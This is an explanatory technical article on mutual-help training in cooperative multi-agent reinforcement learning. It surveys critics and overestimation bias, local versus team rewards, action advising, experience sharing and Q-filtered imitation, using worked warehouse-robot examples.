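# Mutual-help training in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

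## Teams whose members each have their own reward

Mutual-help training teaches a team of learning agents to help one another when each agent receives a reward only for its own results. Qiu, Jin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Promoting Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mutual Help*. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or players in a video game, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent works out which actions by its teammates would serve it best, and the teammates learn to imitate those actions when doing so does little harm to their own results.

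### Robots, rewards and returns

Three robots carry parcels through a warehouse with one narrow doorway. Each robot earns a point when it delivers its own parcel and loses a point when it hits something. The standard model for this situation is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states (where the robots and parcels are), a set of actions for each robot, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each robot. "Markov" means that the current state holds all the information that bears on the next one. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) explains that both the next state and the rewards can depend on the joint action, which is the combination of what all the agents do at the same moment. For example, whether robot 1 gets through the doorway depends on whether robot 2 is standing in it. Each robot $i$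 usually sees only part of the state, called its observation $o_i$.

The points in this warehouse are local rewards, which means each robot earns points for its own results. A team reward would be a single number, usually the sum of the local rewards, that every robot receives.

A robot's policy $\pi_i$ is the rule, here a neural network, that turns its observation into an action $a_i$. Training aims to raise the robot's return, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

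$$R_i=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{i,t}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a delivery ten steps from now adds about 0.35 points to the return instead of 1.

The return isn't known in advance, so robot $i$ learns to estimate it with a critic, or Q-function, $Q_i$. The critic takes observations and actions as input and outputs the return that robot $i$ can expect from that point on. The advantage of an action is how much higher its expected return is than the current policy's average in the same state. If the critic gives 0.6 for waiting at the doorway and the current policy averages 0.5 in that state, waiting has an advantage of 0.1.

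### A critic for the whole team, a policy for one robot

Actor-critic learning trains the two networks together. The policy (the actor) picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. Training then moves the critic's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new situation, and makes the actor more likely to pick actions to which the critic gives higher estimates.

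This loop works less well when several robots learn at once. Suppose robot 2 used to barge through the doorway but has since learnt to stop. Robot 1's stored experience of the doorway is now out of date. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem, known as non-stationarity, in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. They observed that, given the current state and every agent's action, the probability of each next state doesn't depend on the policies that produced those actions. The environment therefore stays stable for a critic that receives every agent's action as input, even while the policies change.

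The robots therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. The critics, which are used only during training, receive the observations and actions of all the robots. After training, each robot acts on its own observation alone, so it needs no radio link to the others.

Lowe and colleagues called their algorithm multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. It has a separate critic for each agent, so the agents may have different rewards, even opposed ones. In the notation of Qiu and colleagues, who built mutual help on top of it, the critic of agent $i$ minimises

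$$L_{i,\text{critic}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(\boldsymbol{o},a_1,\dots,a_n)-y_i)^2\big],\qquad y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(\boldsymbol{o}',a_1',\dots,a_n')$$

Training samples past moments from the replay buffer, a store of the team's experience, each with all observations $\boldsymbol{o}$ and all actions taken. For each moment, the target $y_i$ is the local reward that agent $i$ received plus the discounted estimate for the next moment. The loss is the squared gap between the critic's estimate and this target, averaged over the sampled moments. The primes on $Q_i'$ and on the policies that supply the next actions $a_1',\dots,a_n'$ mark slowly updated copies of the networks, without which the target would shift with every update.

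The actor of agent $i$ minimises

$$L_{i,\text{actor}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-Q_i(\boldsymbol{o},a_1,\dots,a_i,\dots,a_n)\big|_{a_i=\pi_i(o_i)}\big]$$

Here the critic rates the agent's current choice of action together with its teammates' recorded actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise that rating. The minus sign is there because training minimises the loss. MADDPG is no longer widely used (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*), but other methods use its centralised critic extensively.

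### Why critics overrate actions that agents have rarely tried

The whole scheme depends on the critic, and critics tend to overestimate the value of actions, partly because they have little data on some of them. A network estimates an action's value from data on that action and similar ones, so its estimate for a rarely tried action can be far off. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error and noted that it need not be an overestimate.

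Training pushes the actor towards the action the critic rates highest, which is often one the critic has overrated. As a result, even errors that average zero can lead to overestimation. Suppose (an invented example) that two actions are both worth 10 and that the critic misjudges each by 2, up or down with equal chance and independently. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 12 three times in four and 8 otherwise, which averages 11.

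The inflated value then enters the target $y_i$ for the previous time step, so the critic also learns to overrate the states and actions that lead there. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved under mild assumptions that single-agent actor-critic learning has this bias. They also described a feedback loop that can follow, in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next policy update reinforces that action.

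An agent that keeps collecting experience can correct an overrated action by trying it, earning less than estimated, and lowering the estimate. To find out what happens without this correction, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained two agents on the same stream of data from a simulated hopping robot, but let only one of them choose the actions. The other agent did much worse in every trial. This matters for mutual help, where an agent's critic has to rate actions that its teammates could take but may rarely have taken.

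Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, checked whether MADDPG has the same weakness. On a cooperative navigation task, they sampled recent states and actions, continued play from there to measure the actual return, and compared it with the critic's estimate. MADDPG tended to overestimate the return, especially early in training. This did not happen in every run, but the runs in which it did ended with much worse performance.

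Their variant, MATD3, trains two critics for each agent and puts the lower estimate into the target:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\min_{k=1,2}Q'_{i,k}(\boldsymbol{o}',a_1',\dots,a_n')$$

With the invented errors above, the lower of two independent estimates of a single action worth 10 averages 9, so the bias is now downward. This does less harm than overestimation, which draws the policy toward the overrated action and spreads the error into later targets. The policy moves away from an underrated action, so the error does not spread this way. However, a good action can presumably go untried for a long time because both critics happen to underestimate it.

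Over 20 trials per task, MATD3 learnt cooperative navigation faster than MADDPG, with a similar final result, and did clearly better on a cooperative communication task. Of four adversarial tasks, it did worse than MADDPG only on the one where a team has to keep changing its code to shut out an eavesdropper. MATD3 updates its policies less often than its critics, and this delay hurt its performance on that task.

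### What an agent's training leaves out

Better critics do not fix a separate problem with how the actor uses them. Suppose robots 1 and 2 reach the doorway at the same moment, and robot 2 has to reverse down a long aisle if robot 1 goes first. Robot 1's critic gives 9.0 for going first and 8.8 for waiting. Robot 2's critic gives 4.0 if robot 1 goes first and 8.0 if robot 1 waits (the numbers are again invented). Waiting would raise the team's total from 13.0 to 16.8, but MADDPG trains robot 1 to go first because its actor is trained only to maximize its own critic's value.

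Robot 2's critic takes robot 1's action as an input, and its value is 4.0 points higher when robot 1 waits. But robot 2's actor loss can change only robot 2's action, and robot 1's actor loss contains only $Q_1$, so neither loss uses this difference to train robot 1's actor.

In symbols, let $J_j$ be the expected return of agent $j$ and $J$ the sum over the team. The direction in which agent $i$ should change its policy to benefit the team is

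$$\nabla_{\pi_i}J=\nabla_{\pi_i}J_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla_{\pi_i}J_j$$

The sum on the right is agent $i$'s effect on everybody else. Le and Ta (2026) observe in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that learning from local rewards in effect sets every term of this sum to zero. Qiu and colleagues make the same criticism of centralised critics, which they say take in teammates' actions mainly to cope with non-stationarity, while each agent still optimises only its own return.

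Agents with local rewards can still learn to cooperate when helping raises their own return. If robot 2, stuck in its aisle, would later hold up robot 1, the delay lowers robot 1's return, and $Q_1$ can come to reflect this. But agents don't learn from local rewards to give help that benefits only others.

### Paying everyone the same

A team reward would remove the conflict, because Robot 1 would then gain 16.8 from waiting and 13.0 from going first. But sharing rewards makes it harder to work out which agent earned what, which is called the credit assignment problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that gather resources on a grid and share every point. If agent A spots a resource and mistakenly walks away from it just as agent B picks up another one elsewhere, the shared reward is positive, so A's training may reinforce walking away. With individual rewards in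 the same game, an agent may do best by first taking the resources close to its teammate, even though the team then needs longer to collect everything.

Learning from a shared reward gets harder as teams grow. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved that, in the worst case, algorithms that learn only from a global reward need a number of examples that rises roughly linearly with the number of agents. They also showed that for a class of algorithms using local rewards, the number rises only logarithmically. Going by these growth rates alone, a move from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies the first requirement by about 100 and the second by 3. Le and Ta compared both kinds of reward in a food-gathering game, using the same learning algorithm. The team reward led to cooperation in both of their scenarios, but learning was noisier in large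 teams. Local rewards could speed up learning, but could also lead to poor joint behaviour where the task required agents to work together.

Giving teammates separate rewards can sharply lower the team's return. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game, using a layout where a counter separates two simulated chefs and one has to pass ingredients to the other. The chefs always split the reward for a finished soup equally. They also earned small bonuses for useful steps, such as putting an ingredient into the pot, and the experiment changed only who received these bonuses. The average return over five training runs was 65.6 when the chefs shared the bonuses and 0.4 when each bonus went to the chef who performed the step.

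In a second test, with a different set of bonuses, the same switch cut useful ingredient placements from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier no longer received any reward for them. The layout is an extreme case, since neither chef can make a soup alone. Results with shared bonuses also varied a lot between runs. Still, the return fell in every run of both tests, even though the switch did not change the team's total reward for any given behaviour.

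However, there is evidence that agents often learn rather well from a team reward that doesn't separate their individual contributions. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training language models to work in teams, cites results from 2020 and 2022 on the combat game StarCraft, where agents that shared one policy network and learnt from the team reward alone matched methods designed to assign credit. *Avalon-M1* also trains without individual credit, as does *s$^3$* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents. In *s$^3$*, eight separate teams attempt the same problem, and every member of a team receives the same advantage: the team's reward minus the average of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. The training updates for behaviour common to good and bad teams therefore cancel out.

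This is consistent with Bagnell and Ng's bound, which concerns the worst case, since a benchmark can be much easier than that. But the comparison requires repeated attempts at an identical problem, which are easier to arrange in a simulator than in a working warehouse.

Other methods mix local and team rewards. Le and Ta use a graph of which agents can affect which others to decide whose rewards an agent should count. Mutual help leaves the local rewards unchanged and uses the teammates' critics to provide the information missing from robot 1's training.

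## Advice, shared experience and team rewards, 2003 to 2023

Mutual-help training differs in purpose from most earlier work in which reinforcement-learning agents learned from one another. In that work, one agent passed on a demonstration, a recommended action or a record of its experience so that another would learn its own task faster. Other researchers tried to make agents cooperate by training them on local and team rewards at once.

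### Watching a mentor

An agent can learn from another agent that makes no effort to teach it. Price and Boutilier called this implicit imitation in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011, first published in 2003). The learner watches a mentor that already performs well and records which state follows which. It does not need to know which actions the mentor took, and the two may have different goals.

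In an invented example, a mentor always gets from a certain aisle to the loading bay in one step, and the learner already knows the loading bay is worth 10 points to it. If the learner has the same abilities as the mentor, one of its own actions must make the same move. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward in the aisle itself, the aisle is worth at least 9 points to the learner. The learner can work this out before visiting the aisle, which gives it a reason to explore there. Because the learner values states by its own rewards, it can ignore a mentor whose route leads to nothing it needs.

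The inference fails if the mentor can do things that the learner can't, such as climb stairs. Price and Boutilier therefore added a test of whether the learner can reproduce the mentor's move, and a repair procedure that looks for a way to approximate the mentor's path. They demonstrated the method on navigation problems. They assumed that the learner sees the complete state, which a robot with a limited view does not.

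### Advice on a budget

In action advising, a teacher watches a student practise and sometimes tells it what to do. The student carries out the advised action and learns from the result, as it does from an action it tries at random. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied a teacher that had already mastered the task and could give advice only a fixed number of times. They had in mind human students, whose patience is limited, but communication between machines can be limited too.

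The teacher has to decide when to spend its advice. Torrey and Taylor's simplest rule was to advise in the first states that the student meets, when it knows least. Another rule saves advice for important states, and measures the importance of a state $s$ with the teacher's own critic:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The teacher gives advice only when a state's importance, the difference in value between its best and worst actions, reaches a set threshold. If a warehouse robot's best action at a doorway is worth 9 points and its worst is worth 2, the doorway has an importance of 7. In an open aisle, where every action is worth about 5, the importance is near zero and advice would be wasted.

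Advice is also wasted on a student that was already about to choose the right action. To avoid this, the student can announce its intended action and let the teacher correct it, which requires extra communication. Alternatively, the teacher can try to predict the action from the student's recent behaviour. This proved hard in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a slope. The predictions were right at most about half the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing among the three actions.

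The effect of a given amount of advice depended on when the teacher gave it and on the student's starting estimates. A student that starts with high estimates for untried actions keeps trying those before repeating the advised one, so Torrey and Taylor started their students with low estimates.

### Advisers that are still learning

A team that learns from scratch has no expert to consult. In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), da Silva, Glatt and Costa let all the agents advise one another while they learned. Agents in such a team will have explored different parts of the environment, so an agent new to a situation may have a teammate with a lot of experience in it.

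The importance rule doesn't suit these agents, because their critics' values still swing widely. Da Silva and colleagues had each agent judge its confidence by counting how often it had been in the state, $n$. The probabilities that it asks for advice and that it answers a request are

$$P_{\text{ask}}=(1+\upsilon_a)^{-\sqrt{n}},\qquad P_{\text{give}}=1-(1+\upsilon_g)^{-\log_2 n}$$

where $\upsilon_a$ and $\upsilon_g$ are constants that the designer sets. With both at 0.5 (a value chosen here for illustration), an agent on its first visit asks with probability 0.67 and never answers. After 16 visits it asks with probability 0.20 and answers with probability 0.80. Each agent has one budget for receiving advice and another for giving it.

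An agent that decides to ask for advice sends its request to every teammate within reach. A teammate that decides to answer runs its own policy on the asker's state and sends back the resulting action. If several teammates reply, the asker picks one of the suggested actions. If none reply, it explores as usual. In simulated robot football, this kind of advice improved learning even when all the agents started with no knowledge. The visit count is a crude measure of confidence, as da Silva and colleagues acknowledge, since an agent can visit a state many times and still act badly in it.

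### Learning what to advise

An adviser that recommends the action it would take itself may not teach well, since a student sometimes learns more from trying something else. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) therefore had agents learn when to ask for advice and what to advise. Their algorithm, LeCTR, trains two agents that receive the same team reward. Each agent has a task policy, a student policy and a teacher policy.

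The student policy takes as input the agent's own observation and its critic's values for each action, and decides whether to ask for advice. The teacher policy receives this information from the student, along with the teacher's own values for the same situation, and outputs either an action for the student or no advice. The agents alternate between learning the task, using their current advising policies, and training those policies.

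LeCTR, an algorithm by Omidshafiei and colleagues, rewards advice when the student learns from it. In the version that worked best, the reward is 1 if the student's estimate of its own return is above a threshold after it has learnt from the advised action, and 0 otherwise. In a small repeated game, they also tried rewarding advice with the team reward that followed it. The teachers learnt to dictate the best action every time, and the students received high rewards while the advice lasted but performed poorly without it.

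One test was a hallway of 17 cells in which two agents earned a point by reaching opposite goals. Agents trained with LeCTR ended with an average value of 0.77, compared with 0.56 for agents without advice and 0.67 for the best of the older advising rules. This success depended on which measure of the student's learning was used as the reward. When Omidshafiei and colleagues tried five other measures, the agents ended between 0.13 and 0.25, well below agents without advice.

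### Learning from a teammate's experience

Besides advising each other one action at a time, agents can share everything they observed and did, along with the rewards they received. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), introduced SEAC, a method that does this for tasks in which rewards are rare. If only one robot in a team has made a delivery, the others can learn from that delivery too.

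Each SEAC agent has its own policy $\pi_i$ and its own value function $V_i$, which estimates the return that follows from an observation. Agent $i$ minimises this loss:

$$L_i=-\log\pi_i(a_i|o_i)\,\delta_{i,i}-\lambda\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\pi_i(a_k|o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k|o_k)}\log\pi_i(a_k|o_k)\,\delta_{i,k}$$

$$\delta_{i,k}=r_k+\gamma V_i(o_k')-V_i(o_k)$$

Here $\pi_i(a|o)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ when it observes $o$. $\delta_{i,k}$ estimates the advantage of agent $k$'s action as the reward it brought, plus the discounted value of the next observation, minus the value of the observation before the action. The first term of the loss makes agent $i$ more likely to repeat its own actions that turned out better than expected, and the sum does the same with its teammates' actions. The constant $\lambda$ weights the teammates' experience. Christianos and colleagues set it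 to 1, which gives that experience full weight.

The fraction in the loss, called an importance weight, corrects for using data from another agent's policy. Suppose robot 2 turns left at a junction half the time, while robot 1 would turn left one time in ten. Robot 2's records then contain five times as many left turns as robot 1 would produce, so each left turn counts for 0.1/0.5, or a fifth. Such weights can make training unstable when the two policies are very different. Christianos and colleagues tracked the weights in a warehouse task, and most stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents had learnt similar but not identical behaviour.

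The hardest warehouse task used to test SEAC had four simulated robots, each with a limited view and rewarded only for completed deliveries. After training with SEAC, the team made 24.0 deliveries per episode, compared with 13.8 for robots that learnt only from their own experience and 9.5 for robots that all used a single policy network. SEAC's lead was smaller in a smaller, easier warehouse, where the three teams made 45.1, 40.1 and 36.8 deliveries respectively. Robots trained with MADDPG made no deliveries in either warehouse, although MADDPG matched SEAC in a hunting game. Across the tests, SEAC needed up to 70% fewer training steps than the other methods, and sharing experience added less than 3% to the running time.

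Christianos and colleagues suggest that SEAC does well partly because its agents improve at the same pace. When robots learn separately, one that gets ahead can take all the delivery requests and leave the others with little to learn from. Agents that share a single network also improve together, but they can't develop different roles.

However, SEAC does not teach the robots to help each other. When robot 1 learns from robot 2's experience, it uses robot 2's reward to estimate what it could have earned in robot 2's place. The loss does not measure whether robot 1's actions helped or hurt robot 2.

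### Sharing less

In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) found that two agents exchanging randomly chosen experiences did no better than a single agent. With the researchers' best method for choosing which experiences to share, the agents needed 51% fewer episodes to complete the task.

Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used surprise to select experiences. Each agent measures how far its critic's estimate was from the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for what came next:

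$$\left|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o',a')-Q(o,a)\,\right|$$

Each agent sends its teammates only the experiences with the largest errors, and they add these to their own replay buffers. In Pursuit, a game in which several agents must close in on a target from different sides, this raised the team's reward from 181.4 to 454.5 after 800,000 steps. Sharing between 1% and 10% of experiences worked best. Sharing everything gave a slightly lower final result than sharing nothing, and sharing a small random selection brought no significant gain.

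SEAC gains a lot even though its agents share all their experience. The learning algorithm probably explains much of the difference between this result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who used deep Q-learning, in which agents learn from a buffer of old experiences without importance weights. When Christianos and colleagues added experience sharing to the same kind of algorithm, it helped less than it did in SEAC. The task also matters. In Pursuit, SEAC did poorly at first and needed about ten times as many steps to catch up.

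An error by the sender's critic only roughly indicates what the receiver could learn. Gerstgrasser and colleagues expect this indicator to work when agents are in similar positions, but not when their roles are entirely different.

### Training on local and team rewards together

Advice and shared experience make agents more competent, but agents with purely local rewards still have no incentive to give help that benefits only others. A team reward provides one. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, wanted agents to pursue both kinds of reward without having to mix them into one number. Their algorithm, DE-MADDPG, has one critic that the whole team shares, $Q^{\text{team}}$, and a local critic for each agent, $Q_i^{\text{local}}$. It changes the parameters $\theta_i$ of agent $i$'s policy in the direction

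$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q^{\text{team}}(\boldsymbol{o},a_1,\dots,a_n)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\pi_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i^{\text{local}}(o_i,a_i)\big]$$

Each term combines how the agent's action affects the critic's rating with how the policy's parameters affect that action. The team critic takes all agents' observations and actions as input, while the local critic takes only those of its own agent.

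In the doorway example from the previous section, the team critic would score waiting 3.8 points higher than going first, and robot 1's local critic would score it 0.2 points lower, so their combined score would be higher for waiting.

Sheikh and Bölöni tested the algorithm on four simulated bodyguards escorting an important person through a crowd. The team reward depended on how well their formation protected the person, and each guard lost local reward for standing too close or too far away. In a shopping mall with ten bystanders, MADDPG trained on a weighted mixture of the two rewards had an average team return of −7.59, compared with −6.27 for DE-MADDPG. A version of DE-MADDPG with two more improvements, a pair of team critics to reduce overestimation and more frequent replay of surprising experiences, reached −4.87. MADDPG lacked these improvements, so only the gain from −7.59 to −6.27,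 about half of the total, can be attributed to the separate critics.

Adding the two directions makes the agents pursue both goals throughout training, even where the goals conflict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, included such a conflict in one of their tests. Three agents had to reach a landmark at the same moment, but the landmark was only a fifth of the size of an agent, and the individual rewards discouraged collisions. These rewards guided the agents towards the landmark early in training but later kept them from completing the task.

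Wang and colleagues gave each agent two policies. An individual policy $\pi_i$ learns from frequent individual rewards and chooses the actions during training. A team policy $\hat\pi_i$ learns from the rarer team rewards in the same data, and controls the agent after training. In simplified form, the two policies maximise

$$J_i^{\text{individual}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_i,\pi_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_i^{\text{team}}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\hat\pi_i)$$

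The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and here it penalises both policies when they differ. At first $\beta$ is large and $\alpha$ is small, which draws the team policy towards the individual policy and helps it learn basic skills. Then $\beta$ shrinks and $\alpha$ grows, so the individual policy moves towards the team policy and collects experience in situations where the team does well.

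In a five-a-side football simulation, the team reward came only from goals, while individual rewards encouraged sensible passes and shots. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained with two policies averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, whereas every other method needed at least 20 million. Agents trained on the team reward alone eventually scored about as many goals, so the individual rewards sped up training but didn't raise the final score.

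Both methods need a team reward. Qiu and colleagues, who later compared mutual help with SEAC and DE-MADDPG on a flocking task, raise two objections to this. The stronger one is that a team reward relates each agent to the team as a whole and contains no detail about how one agent affects another. They also object that someone has to design the team reward when the task provides only local ones. This objection is weak for a cooperative team, because the local rewards can be added up, as Qiu and colleagues did for DE-MADDPG.

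### Whose benefit the advice serves

Mutual help resembles action advising in that one agent learns from actions that another recommends. In action advising, the adviser recommends what is good for the learner, whereas in mutual help an agent recommends the action that is best for itself.

At the doorway, robot 1 does slightly better by going first, but robot 2 gains far more if robot 1 waits. Under the method of da Silva and colleagues, robot 2 advises robot 1 to do what robot 2 would do in robot 1's position. If robot 2 is well trained on local rewards, it recommends going first. In mutual help, the method of Qiu and colleagues, robot 2 uses its own critic to find which action by robot 1 would bring robot 2 the highest return, which in this case is waiting.

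A student benefits from following a competent adviser, so the main danger is an adviser that doesn't know the task. For this reason, da Silva and colleagues made their agents estimate their own confidence. In mutual help, robot 1 can lose by taking the action robot 2 expects of it, even if robot 2's critic is accurate. Robot 1 must therefore decide how much to give up, and Qiu and colleagues have it check the expected action against its own critic. Some agents that learn from demonstrations use a similar check, imitating a demonstrated action only when its value, according to their critic, is higher than that of their own choice.

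The distinction matters for agents with local rewards. It disappears when all agents receive the same team reward, as in LeCTR, because whatever raises one agent's return raises everyone's. Research on recommended actions continued in 2024 and 2025 with suggestion sharing, in which each agent suggests to its teammates how likely they should be to take each action.

### Do teachers and students have to be identical?

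Qiu and colleagues also argue that methods in which agents teach one another, among which they include SEAC, only work with identical agents, because otherwise an agent can't directly use another's instructions. The earlier methods differ a good deal on this point:

| Method | What the agents must have in common | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit imitation (Price and Boutilier) | States that correspond to each other | Actions and goals |
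| Advice on a budget (Torrey and Taylor) | A set of actions | Learning algorithm and description of the state |
| Simultaneous advising (da Silva and colleagues) | Rewards that are the same in the same situation; advice the asker can carry out | Learning algorithm and internal representation |
| LeCTR (Omidshafiei and colleagues) | A team reward; observations that the teacher can interpret | Learning algorithm and the meaning of each action |
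| SEAC (Christianos and colleagues) | The same possible observations and actions | Rewards, if one agent's experience is still useful to another |
| Selective sharing (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | The same possible observations and actions, with the same effects | Learned behaviour |

The claim is roughly right for shared experience, because an agent gains little from a record of an action it can't take, such as turning left. Neither SEAC nor selective sharing has a way to translate such a record into actions the agent can take.

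The claim is too broad for advice. Torrey and Taylor found that teachers could significantly affect the learning of students that used different learning methods from theirs and described the game differently. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) also had teachers advise students unlike themselves, in the arcade game Pac-Man. They found that the quality of an adviser depends on both its average score and how much its score varies relative to that average.

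Omidshafiei and colleagues ran the most direct test. They put two agents in a small room and rotated one agent's actions, so that the command for "up" in one agent meant "right", "down" or "left" in the other. Under two of the older advising rules, the teacher sends the command it would use itself. These rules worked well when the agents had identical actions but scored zero when the actions were rotated, because the advice led the student away from any reward. LeCTR learnt fastest at every rotation, since its teacher learns from the effect each command has on the student.

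The failure of the two older rules supports Qiu and colleagues' argument when the student copies advice directly. LeCTR's success shows that an adviser can learn to account for the difference between the agents. But the test was easy, because both agents could still make the same four movements.

Mutual help also avoids the translation problem, by giving each agent's critic its teammates' actions as input from the start of training. The critic can therefore rate actions that the agent could never perform itself. A crane, for example, could learn where a lorry should stop without being able to drive. Its critic still needs enough experience of lorries stopping in different places to rate those actions accurately.

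## Imitating only actions that look better, 2018 to 2022

In mutual help, an agent uses its own critic to decide whether to imitate the action a teammate expects of it. This yes-or-no test, called the gate, comes from research on single robots that learn from imperfect human demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues adopted it from their group's earlier work on flocking, in which agents imitated a hand-built controller.

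### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) taught a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. The arm earned a reward only when blocks were in place, and random movements almost never even grasp a block, so the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality, some with dropped blocks.

The arm learnt with an actor and a critic, as MADDPG agents do. Nair and colleagues, who presented the work at a robotics conference in 2018, added a behaviour-cloning loss to the actor's training. For each demonstrated state $s_k$, this loss measures the squared difference between the action $a_k$ that the human took and the action that the policy would take:

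$$L_{BC}=\sum_k\lVert\pi(s_k)-a_k\rVert^2$$

On its own, this loss keeps pulling the policy back to the demonstrations, even after the arm has found something better. The Q-filter removes the pull in those states:

$$L_{BC}=\sum_k\lVert\pi(s_k)-a_k\rVert^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_k,a_k)>Q(s_k,\pi(s_k))\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the critic assigns a higher value to the human's action than to the policy's own, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the critic's value is 6 for the human's grip on a block and 4 for the arm's. The arm then learns to copy the human. If it later finds a grip worth 7, the imitation loss for that state drops to zero. Imitation can therefore end at different times in different states, and nobody has to decide in advance when to phase it out.

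In the three-block task, where only a complete stack earned a reward, the arm succeeded 99% of the time. Pure imitation reached 1%, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached 0%, even though the arm also learnt from its failures by treating the place where a block ended up as the goal.

Most of this success came from the imitation loss. Without it, the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never managed the taller stacks. Without the filter, it learnt to stack three blocks more slowly, but results on taller stacks were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that bad demonstrations did less harm on taller stacks because the arm earned a reward for each block it placed and so relied less on demonstrations. They had only two training runs each for four and five blocks and one for six, too few to settle whether the filter helps on taller stacks.

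### When the critic is wrong

A filter of this kind depends on the critic's ratings, which are poor early in training, so it can block good demonstrations and let bad ones through. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared the Q-filter with an imitation term that fades gradually, and every result with the filter was worse. The paper gives the critic's early errors and the filter's abrupt switch as possible reasons.

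*SCAPE* (2021), a paper on teaching robots how stiffly to move, also reports that the filter's on/off switch tends to make the training updates oscillate, which can keep the policy from settling. When two actions have nearly equal ratings, a tiny change in the critic can turn the whole imitation term on or off.

One remedy is to tolerate small differences. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023), the learner copies a demonstrated action $a$ if

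$$Q(s,a)>Q(s,\pi(s))-\epsilon\,|Q(s,\pi(s))|$$

If the learner's own action is rated 8.0 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05 (illustrative numbers), the learner copies any demonstration rated above 7.6, including those that look slightly worse than its own action.

### An agent's own best attempts

An agent without a demonstrator can still copy itself. In some of its attempts it will have done well by chance, and ordinary training may not use these often enough for the agent to learn how to repeat them. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, stored past episodes along with the return $R$ that followed each action, and added two losses:

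$$L_{\text{policy}}=-\log\pi(a|s)\,\big(R-V(s)\big)_+\qquad L_{\text{value}}=\tfrac12\big\lVert\big(R-V(s)\big)_+\big\rVert^2$$

$V(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the return from state $s$, and the subscript plus sign turns negative numbers into zero. If the estimate was 6 and an old attempt returned 10, the policy loss makes the action in that attempt more likely, with a weight of 4. An attempt that returned 3 has no effect. The filter therefore prevents the agent from imitating its failures and its ordinary attempts. The value loss also raises the estimate towards 10, and once the estimate reaches 10, the old attempt stops affecting the policy.

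The Q-filter compares two estimates from the critic. Self-imitation compares an estimate with a return that the agent actually received, which removes one source of error but introduces another, because a high return may have followed a poor action by chance. Oh and colleagues' theoretical argument for their filter assumes an environment without randomness.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to fetch a key before it can open a door. The baseline agent often picked up the key but didn't learn to do so consistently. With self-imitation, it quickly learnt to get the key and went on to find the door. Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation improved the baseline's score in 35 and raised the median score from 96% to 139% of human performance.

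Self-imitation can also trap an agent in a mediocre strategy. In a small grid world with two apples near the start and a treasure behind a locked door, agents that used self-imitation alone often settled for the apples. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places solved this. In the game Venture, the agent never found a reward during training, so it had no good attempt to copy.

### Two learners copying each other

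Self-imitation needs only a small change to work between agents. In *Co-Imitation Learning without Expert Demonstration*, Ning, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained two agents separately on the same task and applied the self-imitation losses to each agent using the other's stored episodes. Each learner copies an action if it brought its peer more reward than the learner would have expected in that state. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, these agents reached a reward of around 5,000, while agents trained with the other methods stayed below 2,000.

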